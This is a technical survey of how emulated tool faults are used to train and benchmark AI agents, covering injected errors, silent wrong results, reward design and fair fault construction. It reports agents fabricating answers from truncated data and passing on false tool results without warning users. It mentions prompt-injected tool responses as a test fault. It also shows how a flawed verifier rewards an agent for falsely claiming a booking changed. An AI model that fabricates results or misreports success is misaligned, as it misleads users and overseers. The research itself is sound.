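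The prompt also contradicts itself. Its description of the machine lists 41 GB of free space, so an agent that checks the disk before installing could see either figure. A download that reached 100 percent also shouldn't leave a partly downloaded package. The emulator has to resolve these contradictions without guidance, and may do so differently in each attempt at the task.

The trigger for a fault works best as a description of the call that should fail. An instruction to fail the fourth call may make the installation fail in a recorded session, but an agent that checks the disk first will get the error on a different command.

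### Training with and without instructions

The Qwen Team tested instructed emulation on MCP tools. They started from sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had solved tasks using real tools, and kept only those that passed an automatic check. From these sessions they built three-part prompts for the emulator. The first part gave the tools' schemas and the server's configuration. The second summarized the hidden state, such as database contents, permissions and which services were available. The third specified how to respond at each turn, including which errors to inject, which intermediate results to withhold, what format to use, and what final state the task required.

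The emulator was their 397-billion-parameter model, and the agent had 35 billion parameters. They tested the agent on real tools, with tasks that were not in training. Tool Decathlon covers 32 applications, and MCPMark has 127 tasks on six kinds of server. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | Before training | Uninstructed emulator | Instructed emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
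| MCPMark, overall | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| – file system | 16.7 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| – GitHub | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| – Postgres database | 28.6 | 42.9 | 47.6 |
| – Notion | 25.0 | 32.1 | 42.9 |
| – Playwright browser | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| – WebArena websites | 33.3 | 28.6 | 38.1 |

When the emulator was not instructed to produce faults, the agent trained on it gained 3.1 points on MCPMark, or about four tasks, and lost 0.9 points on Tool Decathlon. When the emulator was instructed to produce them, the agent gained 12.3 points on MCPMark and 3.7 on Tool Decathlon. Both tests used real tools, so these gains can't have come just from exploiting quirks of the emulator.

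The faults may not account for all of the improvement, because the instructions also supplied other information. An emulator that is given the rows in a database can answer a correct query correctly, which would make training more useful even if no call failed. Having the required final state also helps it keep the task solvable. The Qwen Team attributes the weak result without instructions to the emulator lacking the grounding to respond faithfully, which is an argument for giving it hidden state. They don't specify whether the uninstructed emulator still received the summary of that state. Even if it did, the instructed one also had the response formats and success conditions.

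Separating the causes would take at least one more training run. Let $s_{gf}$ be the agent's score after training, where $g$ is 1 if the emulator receives the hidden state, formats and success conditions, and $f$ is 1 if it also receives orders to produce faults. Then

$$\text{effect of grounding} = s_{10} - s_{00}, \qquad \text{effect of faults} = s_{11} - s_{10}$$

On MCPMark, the published scores are roughly $s_{00} = 24.6$ and $s_{11} = 33.8$. The missing score is $s_{10}$, for a well-informed emulator whose tools all work. If it were 33, the faults would have contributed almost nothing, and if it were 26, they would account for most of the gain. Running injected errors and withheld results separately would show which kind of fault helped. All the runs should use the same tasks and the same amount of training, and the final test should include real tools that fail, because the overall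 success rate can rise without any improvement in recovery. The Qwen Team's search experiment doesn't provide the missing comparison, because all of its emulated training used instructions.

### Changing the expected answer with the response

A fault can change what the agent ought to do, so a verifier that still expects the original answer will reward the wrong behavior. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is used to test agents and not to train them, deals with this by regenerating the expected answer each time a tool response is altered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes all the tool responses in advance, starting with a version of each task in which everything works. It then picks a tool, rewrites that tool's response in one of five ways, and works out again which calls the agent should make and what a good reply contains.

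| Change to the response | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Padding to 500–1,500 words, with long lists and extra fields | continue, and find the relevant facts |
| An error, such as a refused login or a rate limit | skip the calls that depend on the failed one, and make the others |
| Three to five plausible matches where the tool should return one | ask the user, or choose from the context |
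| Hostile instructions hidden in a text field | continue with the user's task |
| Missing fields or records in a response marked as successful | report what arrived and what is missing |

In one task, the user asks for all orders from the past 30 days. The working tool returns five orders. The altered response has three, with one tracking number and one delivery date missing, but its summary still gives a total of five. The agent makes the same calls in both versions. In the altered version, it should list the three orders, leave the missing values blank, and point out that the total doesn't match the number of orders returned.

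The benchmark has 580 tasks, of which 182 have an altered response. Scripts and a model check each task, three agents attempt it, and at least two people have to approve it. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 on a commercial agent platform, averaged 74.8 percent across all tasks. Naik and colleagues don't report results for the altered tasks separately, and an agent with that score could have passed anywhere from about 20 to 100 percent of them. They also tested guardrails that check each call before it runs. With the guardrails, 30 of the 151 failed tasks succeeded and 2 of the 429 successful ones failed, but it is unclear how many of the 30 were altered tasks.

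The regenerated answers would need changes before anyone used them for training. A response depends only on the call's arguments, so retrying the same call always returns the same error. Agents that make unnecessary calls also generally fail under the grading rules. An agent trained on these tasks would therefore learn never to retry, even when a service is down only briefly.

In *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in training. They keep the correct tool call fixed and alter what surrounds it. If they bury the result in a long system log, the final answer stays the same, and a program can check it. If they replace the result with a connection error or incorrect content, the right answer changes. A judge model, which is given the kind of fault they injected, then decides whether the agent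 noticed and responded properly.

Training raised a 14-billion-parameter agent's scores on two tool-use benchmarks, from 56.5 to 59.9 percent on BFCL v3 and from 53.0 to 59.3 percent on ACEBench. Its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 15.6 to 14.9 percent, perhaps because each of the original training examples involved only one tool and one goal. The training also included distracting tools and ambiguous requests, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the faults.

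### Edge cases and risky situations

An emulator can produce difficult cases without being told to produce a particular fault. In CM2, Zhang and colleagues argue that emulated edge cases make agents more robust. When no recorded response exactly matches a call, a 30-billion-parameter model writes a new one, with instructions to return an error if the arguments are invalid or missing. The prompt has no instructions to simulate outages or return wrong data, so it only calls for errors that the agent caused.

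Reinforcement learning with this emulator beat fine-tuning on recorded dialogues by 8 points on τ²-Bench, 10 on BFCL-V4 and 12 on a third benchmark, ToolSandbox. This comparison of training methods doesn't isolate the effect of the edge cases, because no run left them out. The rewards may even discourage recovery from errors. They come from checklists that GPT-5 writes for each recorded dialogue, and Zhang and colleagues instruct it to assume that no tool call fails. An agent that meets an emulated error and reports it honestly may satisfy none of the items, and the rollout ends if it misses a required one.

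ToolEmu gives its adversarial emulator the goal of creating situations in which an agent is likely to make a mistake. According to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, each of ToolEmu's 144 test cases lists what the user's request leaves out and which risky actions an agent might take. The emulator uses both lists to invent a situation. For example, if a user asks to pay a bill without naming an account, the emulator might create two accounts with similar names. A goal produces more varied situations than a fixed fault does, but it is harder to check whether the emulator followed its instructions because no single response is correct. Developers can also train an emulator to be adversarial instead of prompting it.

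*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) builds on ToolEmu to compare agents' knowledge of risks with their behavior. One test asks agents about a risky action in the abstract, and another puts them in the corresponding situation with emulated tools. Agents often recognized a risk when asked but failed to avoid it during the task. For the same reason, a quiz about timeouts or missing records would probably overestimate how well an agent handles them.

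### How emulators depart from their instructions

The clearest evidence that emulators soften faults comes from *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), in which GPT-6.1 Sol first managed two human workers in Cairo who bought parts and assembled desk lamps. Ahmed and Khalil then built an emulated version in which the same model plays the workers, the shops and the traffic, and an agent reaches them through messaging, email and phone tools. The emulator plays people and businesses instead of software, but its task is much the same. When its instructions let it choose the workers' mistakes, it produced nine, all of them late reports or detours of a few minutes. The real workers had misread instructions, taken wrong turns and changed route without telling anyone, and these mistakes usually caused longer delays.

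Ahmed and Khalil therefore had a program, rather than the model, decide when each worker makes a mistake and what kind it is. The program chooses at random, using rates close to those in the real project. In its next call to the emulator, it includes an instruction to make the mistake, and the emulator only has to act it out. Each of the final ten trials had between five and nine such mistakes.

An emulator may also ignore an instruction or add a fault of its own. In one Memphis trial, a shop was supposed to refer a worker to the technician next door but never did. In another, a technician with capacity for more work refused three times to commit to it, and the agent gave up a planned search for parts.

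Timing is a separate risk. An emulator that has the instruction to simulate a full disk in its prompt from the start may report a full disk when the agent merely lists its files. It may also produce the error on time but then show plenty of space at the next disk check. Memphis is exposed to this because every call to the emulator starts a new session, and only the emulator's notes carry over between calls.

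The emulator's error message may also reveal how to fix the call. In Fission-GRPO, Zhang and colleagues show the error simulator the correct call and ask for an "actionable" message that helps the agent see why its call failed. This makes the simulator more likely to reveal part of the correct call. The prompt in CM2 forbids explanations, hints and advice on fixing a call. That is closer to how many real services behave, but a service whose real errors do contain advice needs an exception.

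Sending each fault instruction only when it is due, as in Memphis, solves several of these problems, because the emulator can't apply or reveal a fault before receiving the instruction for it. The developer still needs a state store for whatever must remain true afterwards.

If the real tools are available, a developer can avoid the compliance problem by having code insert the fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's session with real tools, applies one of 12 types of fault to a recorded response, and runs the agent again. A developer can then change the agent and repeat the identical fault to see whether the change helped. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong result.

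### Checking compliance

A program can check whether an emulator followed the exact parts of an instruction, such as the error code or the percentage that the disk command reports. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, each test case adds an instruction to a recorded session, such as to make a command fail with a particular dependency conflict, and a program checks whether the emulator's next response follows it in the tool's normal format. A second set of cases checks whether a response reflects an earlier event in the session, such as a change to a file. The table gives the percentage of cases each model passed. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

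| Emulator | Obeys order, MCP | Obeys order, terminal | Obeys order, coding tools | Remembers earlier events, MCP | Remembers earlier events, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen emulator, 397B | 63.4 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 78.0 | 51.2 |
| Same model before emulation training | 60.4 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 68.0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 62.0 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.3 | 68.7 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 56.1 |

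The emulator used to train the agent in the MCP experiment thus failed to follow more than a third of the instructions in this test. The training instructions may have been easier to follow, but the agent probably did not encounter all the faults the Qwen Team had planned.

These figures cover one response at a time, but a single fault often affects several. The disk-full instruction, for example, applies to the installation, the cache listing and the disk check. If the Qwen emulator followed each part 59 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all three right in about one attempt in five. The test also doesn't measure how often an emulator produces a fault without being instructed to.

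An emulator that produces only some of the requested faults distorts training unless the developer records which ones appeared. If it omits the fault in three of eight attempts, those three are clean, and a developer who treats them as faulted gives an easy success the same credit as a recovery. Chen and colleagues compute separate averages for clean and faulted attempts, which works only if each attempt is classified by whether the agent encountered a fault, not by whether the developer requested one.

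A second model can check things that a program can't, such as whether a message reveals the answer. Wang and colleagues used one when they collected errors from live services for MCP-Persona. They broke each call in a specific way, and the model confirmed that the service had returned the matching error and had not failed for some other reason. The same filter would work on an emulator's responses, preferably before the agent sees them, so that the emulator can try again. Discarding the agent's finished attempts instead could bias the training data, because an emulator may fail to follow its instructions most often when the agent does something unusual.

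The second model also makes mistakes. The judge that Castellani and colleagues used gave 18 wrong verdicts, though half of these were merely too strict. Judging a whole session is harder. In Memphis, Claude Opus 5.5 audited every trial by reading all of the emulator's inputs and outputs. Ahmed and Khalil reviewed four of these audits by hand and agreed with 13 of the 19 findings. Of the other six, five were not errors, and one was a real error whose effect the auditor had misjudged.

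Even a perfect audit of whether an emulator followed its instructions can't detect a mistake in those instructions. In the real project, technicians missed a promised time in three of five cases. In the emulated version, the technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises, because the file of facts included only one unreliable technician, who worked across the city. Every emulated technician had followed the file, so the auditors had nothing to report. Ahmed and Khalil found the problem only when they compared how often each kind of setback occurred in the emulated and real projects.

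## Emulating wrong results that look right

A developer can instruct the emulator to return a wrong result as easily as a timeout, but training an agent on wrong results is harder. The developer has to know what the right result would have been and leave the agent some way to discover the error. The developer also has to design the reward so that the agent learns to check results, but not every result.

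### Five silent faults from one response

Suppose Ana and Tom Reis have a booking to Lisbon for 12 March, and the agent calls a tool to move it to 14 March. When the tool works, it returns the booking code K7QX2M, the date 14 March, two passengers with fares of $206 each, a total of $412 and the status "changed". A developer can create each of the main silent faults by altering this response.

| Fault | Meaning | What the agent receives | What gives it away |
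|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | a field is false | a total of $472 | the fares add up to $412 |
| Stale value | a field was true earlier | the date 12 March | the agent asked for 14 March |
| Missing rows | part of the data is absent | only Ana's name and fare | the total still covers two fares |
| Wrong entity | the data is true of something else | booking K7QX2W, for another Ana Reis | the booking code |
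| False success message | the tool reports a change it never made | the correct response, word for word | a second look at the booking shows 12 March |

With the false success message, the text is right but the stored booking is wrong. The other four faults affect only the text.

### Silent faults in real tools

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such faults in 15 biology databases and similar resources that agents can reach through the ToolUniverse platform. A language model compared each resource's website, documentation and programming interface to find places where an agent might get less than it asked for. An agent then ran queries aimed at those places. Two of the authors checked the results by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases.

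The programming interfaces caused 52 of these failures, and the code that connects them to ToolUniverse caused 25. One database shows the predicted activity of antimicrobial peptides on its website but leaves it out of the response that programs receive. Another returns an empty organism field for a model whose organism appears elsewhere on the database's site. A third database's search doesn't distinguish a molecule from a chemically modified version of it, so the agent gets data about the wrong entity.

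The queries targeted suspected failures, so the 91 cases can't be used to estimate how often these tools fail, but the mix of problems is more informative. Missing data or fields came up 38 times, and mismatched, incorrect or ambiguous data only 6 times. The method favors omissions, since comparing a website with an interface reveals a missing field more readily than a wrong number. Even so, an emulator that only alters numbers would give the agent no practice with the most common problem in this audit.

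### How agents fare

Agents do much worse with silent faults than with loud ones on every measure in the table. Zhu and colleagues' figures come from runs in which the prompt warned the agent that tools might fail.

| Source | Measure | Loud faults | Silent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | agent treats the result as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | agent recovers from a temporary fault | 81.4% | 27.7% |
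| Zhu and colleagues | agent recovers from a lasting fault | 38.1% | 17.6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | agent states a wrong answer as fact | 16.0% | 35.2% |

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks. The 58.8 percent overstates how well the agents noticed wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had worked. If they would have reported problems at that rate regardless of the values, they noticed only about 44 percent of the wrong values they wouldn't have questioned anyway. The kind of loud fault made almost no difference, with agents reacting to 91.6 percent of timeouts and 91.2 percent of both missing tools and renamed parameters. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and not to the content of the result.

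The silent faults in the ToolMaze benchmark should be easier to spot, because Zhu and colleagues told the model that wrote them to make each error obvious to a human or an AI, giving examples such as a negative number of items in stock. Agents still recovered from fewer than three in ten. Larger models may not solve the problem soon. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point rise in success on clean tasks but only a 4.9-point rise in recovery from faults.

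A failed recovery does less harm if the agent admits the failure. Kaynar and colleagues therefore counted fabrications, which are wrong or unsupported answers that the agent presents as fact. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the four agents' fabrication rates ranged from 6 to 26 percent. Truncated results caused the most, at 38.3 percent. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

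Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the response caused the fabrication by keeping the faulty call the same and varying only the response. The agents fabricated an answer in 35.2 percent of runs when the response contained misleading partial data, 19.8 percent when it was valid but empty, and 16.0 percent when it was an explicit refusal. In 91 percent of runs with truncated or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once.

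Some agents notice an error in a tool's result and pass it on anyway. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of a web search, a code executor and a second model that summarized documents. Across 14 models, the agents adopted a plausible false answer in 68.0 percent of searches, 35.5 percent of calculations and 40.1 percent of summaries. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of cases and the correct value in 64 to 73 percent. Across all models, only 4.2 percent of final answers that used a false search result or calculation warned the user.

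Agents also tend to trust tool results that have been falsified deliberately. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test system, POTEMKIN, that intercepts an agent's tool calls and plants false passages among ten search results. The agents misjudged factual claims 40.2 percent of the time with one false passage and 57.9 percent of the time with five. Newer models did better but still gave wrong verdicts in 26 to 52 percent of cases with five false passages. Because the agents had no independent source to consult, these figures measure how much they trusted the search results rather than how well they could check them.

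False passages misled agents in 54.8 percent of cases when written in the plain style of a news agency, 42.4 percent when written in a formal academic style, and 36.9 percent when written as rumors. Agents also rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was hedged, although the percentages imply only about five extra rejections. An emulator should therefore write false results in the tool's ordinary style, because if they sound doubtful, the agent can learn to judge results by their tone.

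### Building the fault

The emulator should start from a true response, taken from a state store or a real tool. A language model then changes one detail, and a program compares the two versions to confirm that nothing else changed. The program also records the original value, the false value, how long the fault lasts and which calls would reveal it. This record is available to the verifier but hidden from the agent.

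The altered field has to affect the task. Zhu and colleagues give their model a list of the fields that later tools use and require it to change those values instead of adding new fields. In the Lisbon example, a wrong seat number would matter little if the user only wanted the total. An agent that overlooked it would still succeed, and the reward would reinforce the oversight.

The size of the change determines how hard a wrong result is to detect. When Yang and colleagues altered a calculation but kept its sign, agents adopted the result in 56.3 percent of cases. When Yang and colleagues also reversed the sign, the rate fell to 14.7 percent. In searches, agents adopted a plausible wrong answer in 68.0 percent of cases and an unrelated one in 12.6 percent. A developer can therefore start with obvious errors and move on to believable ones, provided the agent can still detect them.

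The agent can detect a wrong total by adding up the fares, which takes no extra call. It has to read the booking back to detect a false success message, and it may need a second source to notice a field that one tool leaves out. The emulator has to keep the data used in these checks consistent with the true state, which is simple if all of it comes from the same store.

What an agent learns from checking depends on how long the fault lasts. *When Tools Lie* (2026) describes tests of mathematical agents in which at most one tool result per trial is wrong, so repeating the calculation gives the right answer. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that an ordinary second attempt works well in that setting, even without an instruction to verify. When the checks could also be wrong, agents still adopted wrong answers after checking. An agent trained only on one-time errors could learn to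 make every call twice. That habit would be useless with the databases that Singh and colleagues audited, because an interface that leaves out a field will leave it out again. Some training faults should therefore persist in one tool while another tool has the correct data.

### Rewarding the right amount of checking

A verifier that checks only the final state of a database will miss many silent faults. In Kraishan's trials, 60.4 percent of runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a clean run, nearly as often as two clean runs matched each other (63.3 percent). A false value that the agent only reads affects its answer to the user but not its writes to the database.

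A verifier that compares the answer with the tool results in the transcript has a similar weakness. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that makes this comparison in code, and it reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent overall. When results were truncated, the rate fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent, because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received. To detect such errors, the verifier needs the original response from the emulator's record.

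The reward should also depend on the final answer, not on whether the agent voices doubt. An agent rewarded for doubt could simply question every result. An agent can also voice doubt and still give the user the false value, as Yang and colleagues found in the reasoning they examined.

Checking has a cost, so the best amount depends on how often results are wrong. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Each check costs 0.02 and has a 60 percent chance of exposing a wrong result, independently of the other checks. An agent that exposes an error always goes on to find the right answer. If a share $\pi$ of results is wrong and the agent makes $k$ checks, its expected reward is

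$$V(k) = 1 - \pi\,(0.4)^k - 0.02\,k$$

The term $(0.4)^k$ is the probability that a wrong result survives all $k$ checks.

| Share of wrong results | No checks | One check | Two checks | Three checks | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.939 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.950 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.937 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.780 | 0.880 | 0.908 | 3 |

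An agent trained with half its results wrong learns to make three checks. If only 1 percent of results are wrong in real use, this habit lowers its reward from 0.990 to 0.939. Checking too little is worse in this example. When 20 percent of results are wrong, an agent that never checks earns 0.800 instead of 0.928.

A developer who wants to give the agent more practice with faults can raise the penalty for each check in proportion to the fault rate. If 5 percent of real results are wrong but 50 percent of training results are, a penalty of 0.20 instead of 0.02 keeps the best number of checks at one. The agent can also do better by adapting its checks to the situation than by always making the same number. Adding up two fares takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even when errors are rare, and consulting a second source is more useful before a payment than before a casual answer.

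Group-based training can upset this balance. Suppose eight attempts at a task receive a correct result, and four of them check it. Those four get a reward of 0.98 and the others get 1, so the GRPO formula gives them advantages of −1 and +1. Now suppose the result is wrong, and the four attempts that check it all catch the error. They get 0.98 and the others get 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore discourages a needless check as strongly as a missed fault, although missing a fault lowers the reward by 49 times as much. The agent will learn to check only if more than half the groups contain a fault, regardless of the size of the penalty for checking.

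Dividing by each group's own standard deviation causes this. A developer can instead divide by the whole batch's standard deviation, while still comparing each attempt with its group's mean. In this example, training then favors checking whenever more than 2 percent of results are wrong, which is the threshold the rewards imply.

Checks can also make an agent reject a correct result. If each check did so 5 percent of the time and made the agent fail the task, the first check would be worthwhile only when at least 11 percent of results were wrong, instead of 3.3 percent. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), for example, a program drew two results independently for every search and replaced them with a "no results" message unless they overlapped enough. With 30 percent of results corrupted, it never accepted a corrupted one, but it accepted only 527 of 1,043. Such a low acceptance rate was almost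 inevitable, because both draws are clean only 49 percent of the time. Depending on the corruption rate, the program raised one model's score on a question-answering test by 0.5 to 5.9 points and lowered another's by 1.7 to 4.8.

### What helps agents catch wrong results

Telling agents to check tool results has had mixed success. Kraishan told two models from one family to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. Their detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls, and the share of wrong calculations they adopted fell from 40.2 to 30.4 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy when the calculations were correct. An instruction to compare results with prior knowledge reduced adoption of false search results from 75.4 to 67.6 percent, but accuracy with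 correct results also fell, from 94.2 to 90.9 percent.

The warning in ToolMaze made a larger difference for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on tasks with a temporary silent fault rose from 6.75 to 43.25 percent. In their prompt, Zhu and colleagues list signs to look for, such as missing fields and unreasonable values, and suggest that other tools may do the same job. They also designed their faults to violate common sense, whereas Kraishan's often just changed a number. A warning probably helps most when the tool's response contains a visible clue. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, which reduced fabrication after most explicit errors but not after truncated results, where it went from 38 to 40 percent.

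The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning helps agents handle faulty results. Kraishan found that reasoning models treated faulty results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts did. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent when they stopped the same agents from reasoning before acting. Part of the difference may come from how Kraishan measured noticing. A judge read only what the agent said next, so an agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

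*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) uses a program to detect wrong tool results for the agent. The program learns rules from sessions in which the tools worked, such as that a price is always positive, and adds a note to any tool response that breaks one. The note describes the violation and lists tools the agent could use next. On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, these notes raised the average completion rate of four models from 10.9 to 28.1 percent.

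Panthi and Abdelfattah then varied the note on other ToolMaze tasks. A warning without the list of tools did no better than no note, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Describing the specific violation did not detectably improve on a generic warning, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. This suggests that an agent can recognize that a result is suspect without being able to work out what to do about it. Training tasks should therefore require the agent to find another route to the answer, not just report that something looks wrong.

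The program's rules flagged 79.6 percent of ToolMaze's silent faults but only about 46 percent of a set modeled on real production incidents. In that set, they caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. The notes didn't raise completion on that set, partly because agents already finished about two-thirds of the tasks despite the faults. Where Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace the false value, it spread in about one run in five. About two-thirds of the runs where it spread still passed, so finishing a task doesn't mean that the answer was free of the error.

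### Whether training carries over to real silent faults

No published study appears to have trained agents to catch emulated silent faults and then tested them on silent faults that occurred naturally in real tools. Xu and colleagues included incorrect results in their reinforcement learning, but general tool-use scores don't measure whether the agent became better at catching them. Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector flagged 0.8 percent of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools, but that test did not involve an agent.

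Yang and colleagues came closest. They trained three models on factual questions with synthetic search results, some of them false, and tested them on real search results in which another model had replaced the correct answer. One method fine-tuned the models on examples that included some in which a model resisted false results. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), used pairs of responses and trained the models to prefer the one that resisted. A third, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), rewarded correct answers whether the search results were true or false. The table gives the percentage of false answers that each model adopted.

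| Model | Before training | Examples of resistance | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8 | 78.6 | 67.4 | 71.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2 | 71.6 | 66.1 | 68.1 |

DPO helped all three models, but by less than 5 points, and the changes from GRPO were all within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on examples of resistance made two of the models worse. These results are discouraging for emulated faults, but they don't test the full design. Each test question had one fixed false answer, which the rewriting model inserted into the search results, so searching again was likely to return the same answer. To resist it, a model often had to trust its memory over the tool. An agent with a reliable second source could instead learn to check results against that source.

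An agent that learns to catch one kind of silent fault may still miss others. For example, it may question wrong totals but accept a list with half its rows missing. Among the newer models that Zhan and colleagues tested, false passages misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least, yet it followed links to fake papers in 58 percent of runs.

Developers could use the failures that Singh and colleagues confirmed to test agents on real tools. They could train one agent on emulated omissions and another on the same tasks without faults, then give both agents questions for which those interfaces return incomplete answers. Where the database's own website shows the missing data, the tester can look up the right answer. The test should also include questions for which the interfaces return complete answers, to count the needless checks that the training has added.

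## Keeping faults recoverable and fair

An emulator can most easily make an agent fail by answering every call with "service unavailable". If a developer rewards the emulator whenever the agent fails, or tells it to make the agent fail, it can produce tasks that no agent could complete. Developers therefore need to check that the agent has a correct way to respond to each fault, and that the verifier rewards that response.

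### Why adversaries make tasks impossible

An adversary rewarded with the negative of the agent's average reward does best by making the task impossible. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* with a simulated hopping robot. The adversary applied forces to the robot's joints. Dennis and colleagues capped its strength at a tenth of the robot's own, then raised the cap to full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the adversary could make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

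Their remedy adds a second agent that attempts the same tasks. The adversary earns the difference between the two agents' rewards, called regret:

$$\text{regret} = U_{\text{second}} - U_{\text{agent}}$$

Both agents score zero on an impossible task, so the adversary gains nothing by creating one. Agents trained this way solved 40 percent of trials in one hard maze and 18 percent in another, compared with 10 percent and 0 percent for agents whose adversary earned $-U$. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) applies the method to web pages and notes a weakness, which is that the adversary can no longer train the first agent if the second stops improving. Rewarding the emulator most when the agent succeeds about half the time also removes the incentive to make tasks impossible.

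Impossible tasks waste computing time when all eight attempts earn 0, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts. Worse, they can teach the agent to lie. Suppose every tool that could move Ana and Tom Reis's booking to 14 March rejects the request, and the verifier is a language model that reads only the agent's final message. Seven attempts report the rejection and earn 0, while one claims that the booking has changed and earns 1. The false claim gets an advantage of +2.65, and each honest report gets −0.38.

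### Three tests of a fair fault

A fair fault leaves the agent a way to succeed, or to report with good reason that the task can't be done. The agent must be able to notice the fault from what it sees, including the results of any reasonable check. The verifier must still score good and bad outcomes correctly. The table applies these three tests to four faults in the same booking.

| Fault | Route | Clue | Correct score |
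|---|---|---|---|
| The change tool times out once, then works. The verifier reads the stored date. | yes | yes | yes |
| The change tool refuses permission throughout. The verifier reads the stored date. | yes, an honest report | yes | no |
| A tool quotes a false but normal-looking fare. Only a tool that the agent has no reason to call shows the true one. The verifier knows the true fare. | yes | no | yes |
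| The change tool reports success but does nothing, and every later lookup shows the false date. The verifier reads the stored date. | no | no | yes |

The lasting refusal passes two tests because its message is plain and the agent can report it. It fails the third because the stored date never becomes 14 March, so the verifier gives an honest report the same 0 as a false claim that the booking was changed. The developer can keep this fault and change the verifier to check for an unchanged booking and a message that says so.

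A clue also has to appear before the agent does something it can't undo. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, points out that the reason to stop may appear only once the agent uses its tools, and that recognizing it late can't reverse an irreversible action. If the only sign of a wrong account number is on the receipt, after the money has been sent, the agent can't learn to prevent the mistake.

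### Fixing the answer before adding the fault

A developer can keep the score valid by determining the correct tool call and final answer before making the task harder. Xu and colleagues call this oracle-preserving augmentation, where the oracle is the recorded correct solution. They start from simple tasks that need one tool. Code checks that each task follows the required format and the tool's rules, and a language model checks that the call suits the request and the answer matches the result. The researchers then add one of six kinds of difficulty.

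| What they add | What stays correct | What scores the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking tools that don't help | call and answer | program |
| Indirect wording in the request | call and answer | program |
| A result in an unusual format | call and answer | program |
| A result buried in long system logs | call and answer | program |
| An error message or an incorrect result | call only | judge model |
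| A request that no tool fits, needs no tool or lacks a required detail | call only | judge model |

The judge receives both the kind of fault and the correct call, which narrows the decision it has to make. It has only 7 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues haven't yet compared its verdicts with human ones.

Training helped most on tests that resembled the added difficulties. The 14-billion-parameter agent's score for recognizing that no available tool fits a request rose from 69.3 to 81.2 percent. On an ACEBench category that includes noisy, reformatted and erroneous results, a 7-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 36.5 to 50.7 percent, but the 14-billion-parameter agent's rose only from 68.6 to 70.4 percent. Both agents lost a point on ACEBench's longer agent tasks.

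The design also limits what an agent can practice. The correct call has one prepared response, and any other call gets a generic error. An agent that gets a connection error can't recover by retrying or switching tools, so reporting the failure is always right.

### Building a route and checking it

An agent needs a route that still works to practice recovery, and a developer can build one into each task. In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues vary the number of routes across four levels. The simplest tasks have a single chain of tools, so the agent can only stop gracefully if a fault persists. Harder levels add direct substitutes for a tool, then alternative chains of several tools, then combinations of both.

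An alternative route around a fault is of little use in training if agents rarely find it. Kaynar and colleagues designed such a route into every task, including those where the fault clears on half of all retries and those where it never clears. But when permission was refused, their agents reached the right result in only 6.6 percent of runs. If every attempt had that chance of success, about 58 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain no success.

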